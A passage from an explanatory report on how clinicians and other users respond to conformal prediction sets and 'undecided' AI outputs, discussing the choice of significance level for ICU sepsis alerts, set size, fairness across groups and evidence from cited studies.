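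The experiment probably overstates the benefit of deferral, because the system used the right answers to hide every wrong prediction, whereas a conformal system would still show some wrong single answers. On the other hand, the cases without AI always came first, so fatigue may have contributed to the later errors.

If staff miss more sepsis after reading "undecided" than they would with no system, lowering α adds missed cases as well as reviews, and a unit should weigh both when choosing α. Showing a prediction can also help clinicians detect more cases. In *Development of an artificial intelligence bacteremia prediction model*, physicians who used a model for bloodstream infection detected more true infections, with no change in how often they correctly ruled one out.

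### Larger and smaller sets

Experiments that vary the prediction sets have mostly used members of the public and general tasks. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) found in a randomized trial that people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets of the same coverage. Conformal sets are larger for harder cases, so their size indicates difficulty. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* reports more mixed results from a large online experiment. On easy images, people did no better with the sets than with the model's top answer or top few answers, and sometimes did worse. The sets helped most on images unlike the model's training data, especially when the sets were small.

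The effect of α depends on how people use a set. Hullman and colleagues describe some who form their own judgment and check whether the set contains it, and others who consider only the answers in the set. In interviews that they cite, clinicians described using sets to rule out a dangerous condition before giving a drug, or to identify patients who should stay in hospital. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two extreme readers. An expert picks the right answer whenever the set contains it, and a guesser picks at random from the set. Applied to the Boston sepsis counts, these give:

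| Confidence | Undecided cases | Expert's accuracy | Guesser's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 17.1% | 85.4% | 76.9% |
| 90% | 29.4% | 89.5% | 74.9% |
| 95% | 49.5% | 95.0% | 70.2% |
| 99% | 74.8% | 98.9% | 61.6% |

Lowering α helps the expert and harms the guesser. Real clinicians fall between the two, and because the undecided patients in that study were hard to judge from the recorded data, clinicians' accuracy on them might be closer to the guesser's than a hospital would want.

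Set size also affects fairness. In randomized trials, *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) found that sets improved accuracy more for some groups than for others, and that giving every group equal coverage widened the gap. Groups that are harder to predict need larger sets to reach the same coverage, and larger sets help the reader less. The study recommends aiming for equal set sizes instead, which conflicts with calibration by group. A hospital that calibrates by group should therefore report set sizes or interval widths for each group alongside coverage.

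A larger set doesn't necessarily mean that experts would also be unsure. In *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, the sets matched experts' labels for images of cervical tissue only about a third of the time. Changing α from 0.05 to 0.20 made little difference.

These findings apply only partly to ICU staff. The deferral study is the closest match, because its participants were clinicians making treatment decisions and the message they saw resembles an undecided sepsis alert. But they answered an online survey without time pressure, and each saw only nine cases, whereas an ICU nurse may see hundreds of forecasts in a shift. The image-labeling results are more relevant to lists of diagnoses than to blood pressure ranges.

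There is less evidence on numerical ranges at the bedside. *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2023) presents SepsisLab, which shows clinicians a range around the predicted risk of sepsis and suggests the laboratory tests most likely to narrow it. Clinicians liked the design, but this doesn't show whether they made better decisions or how wide a range they could still use. A unit could test this by showing its staff past cases with intervals at two significance levels, in random order, and comparing the treatments they choose.
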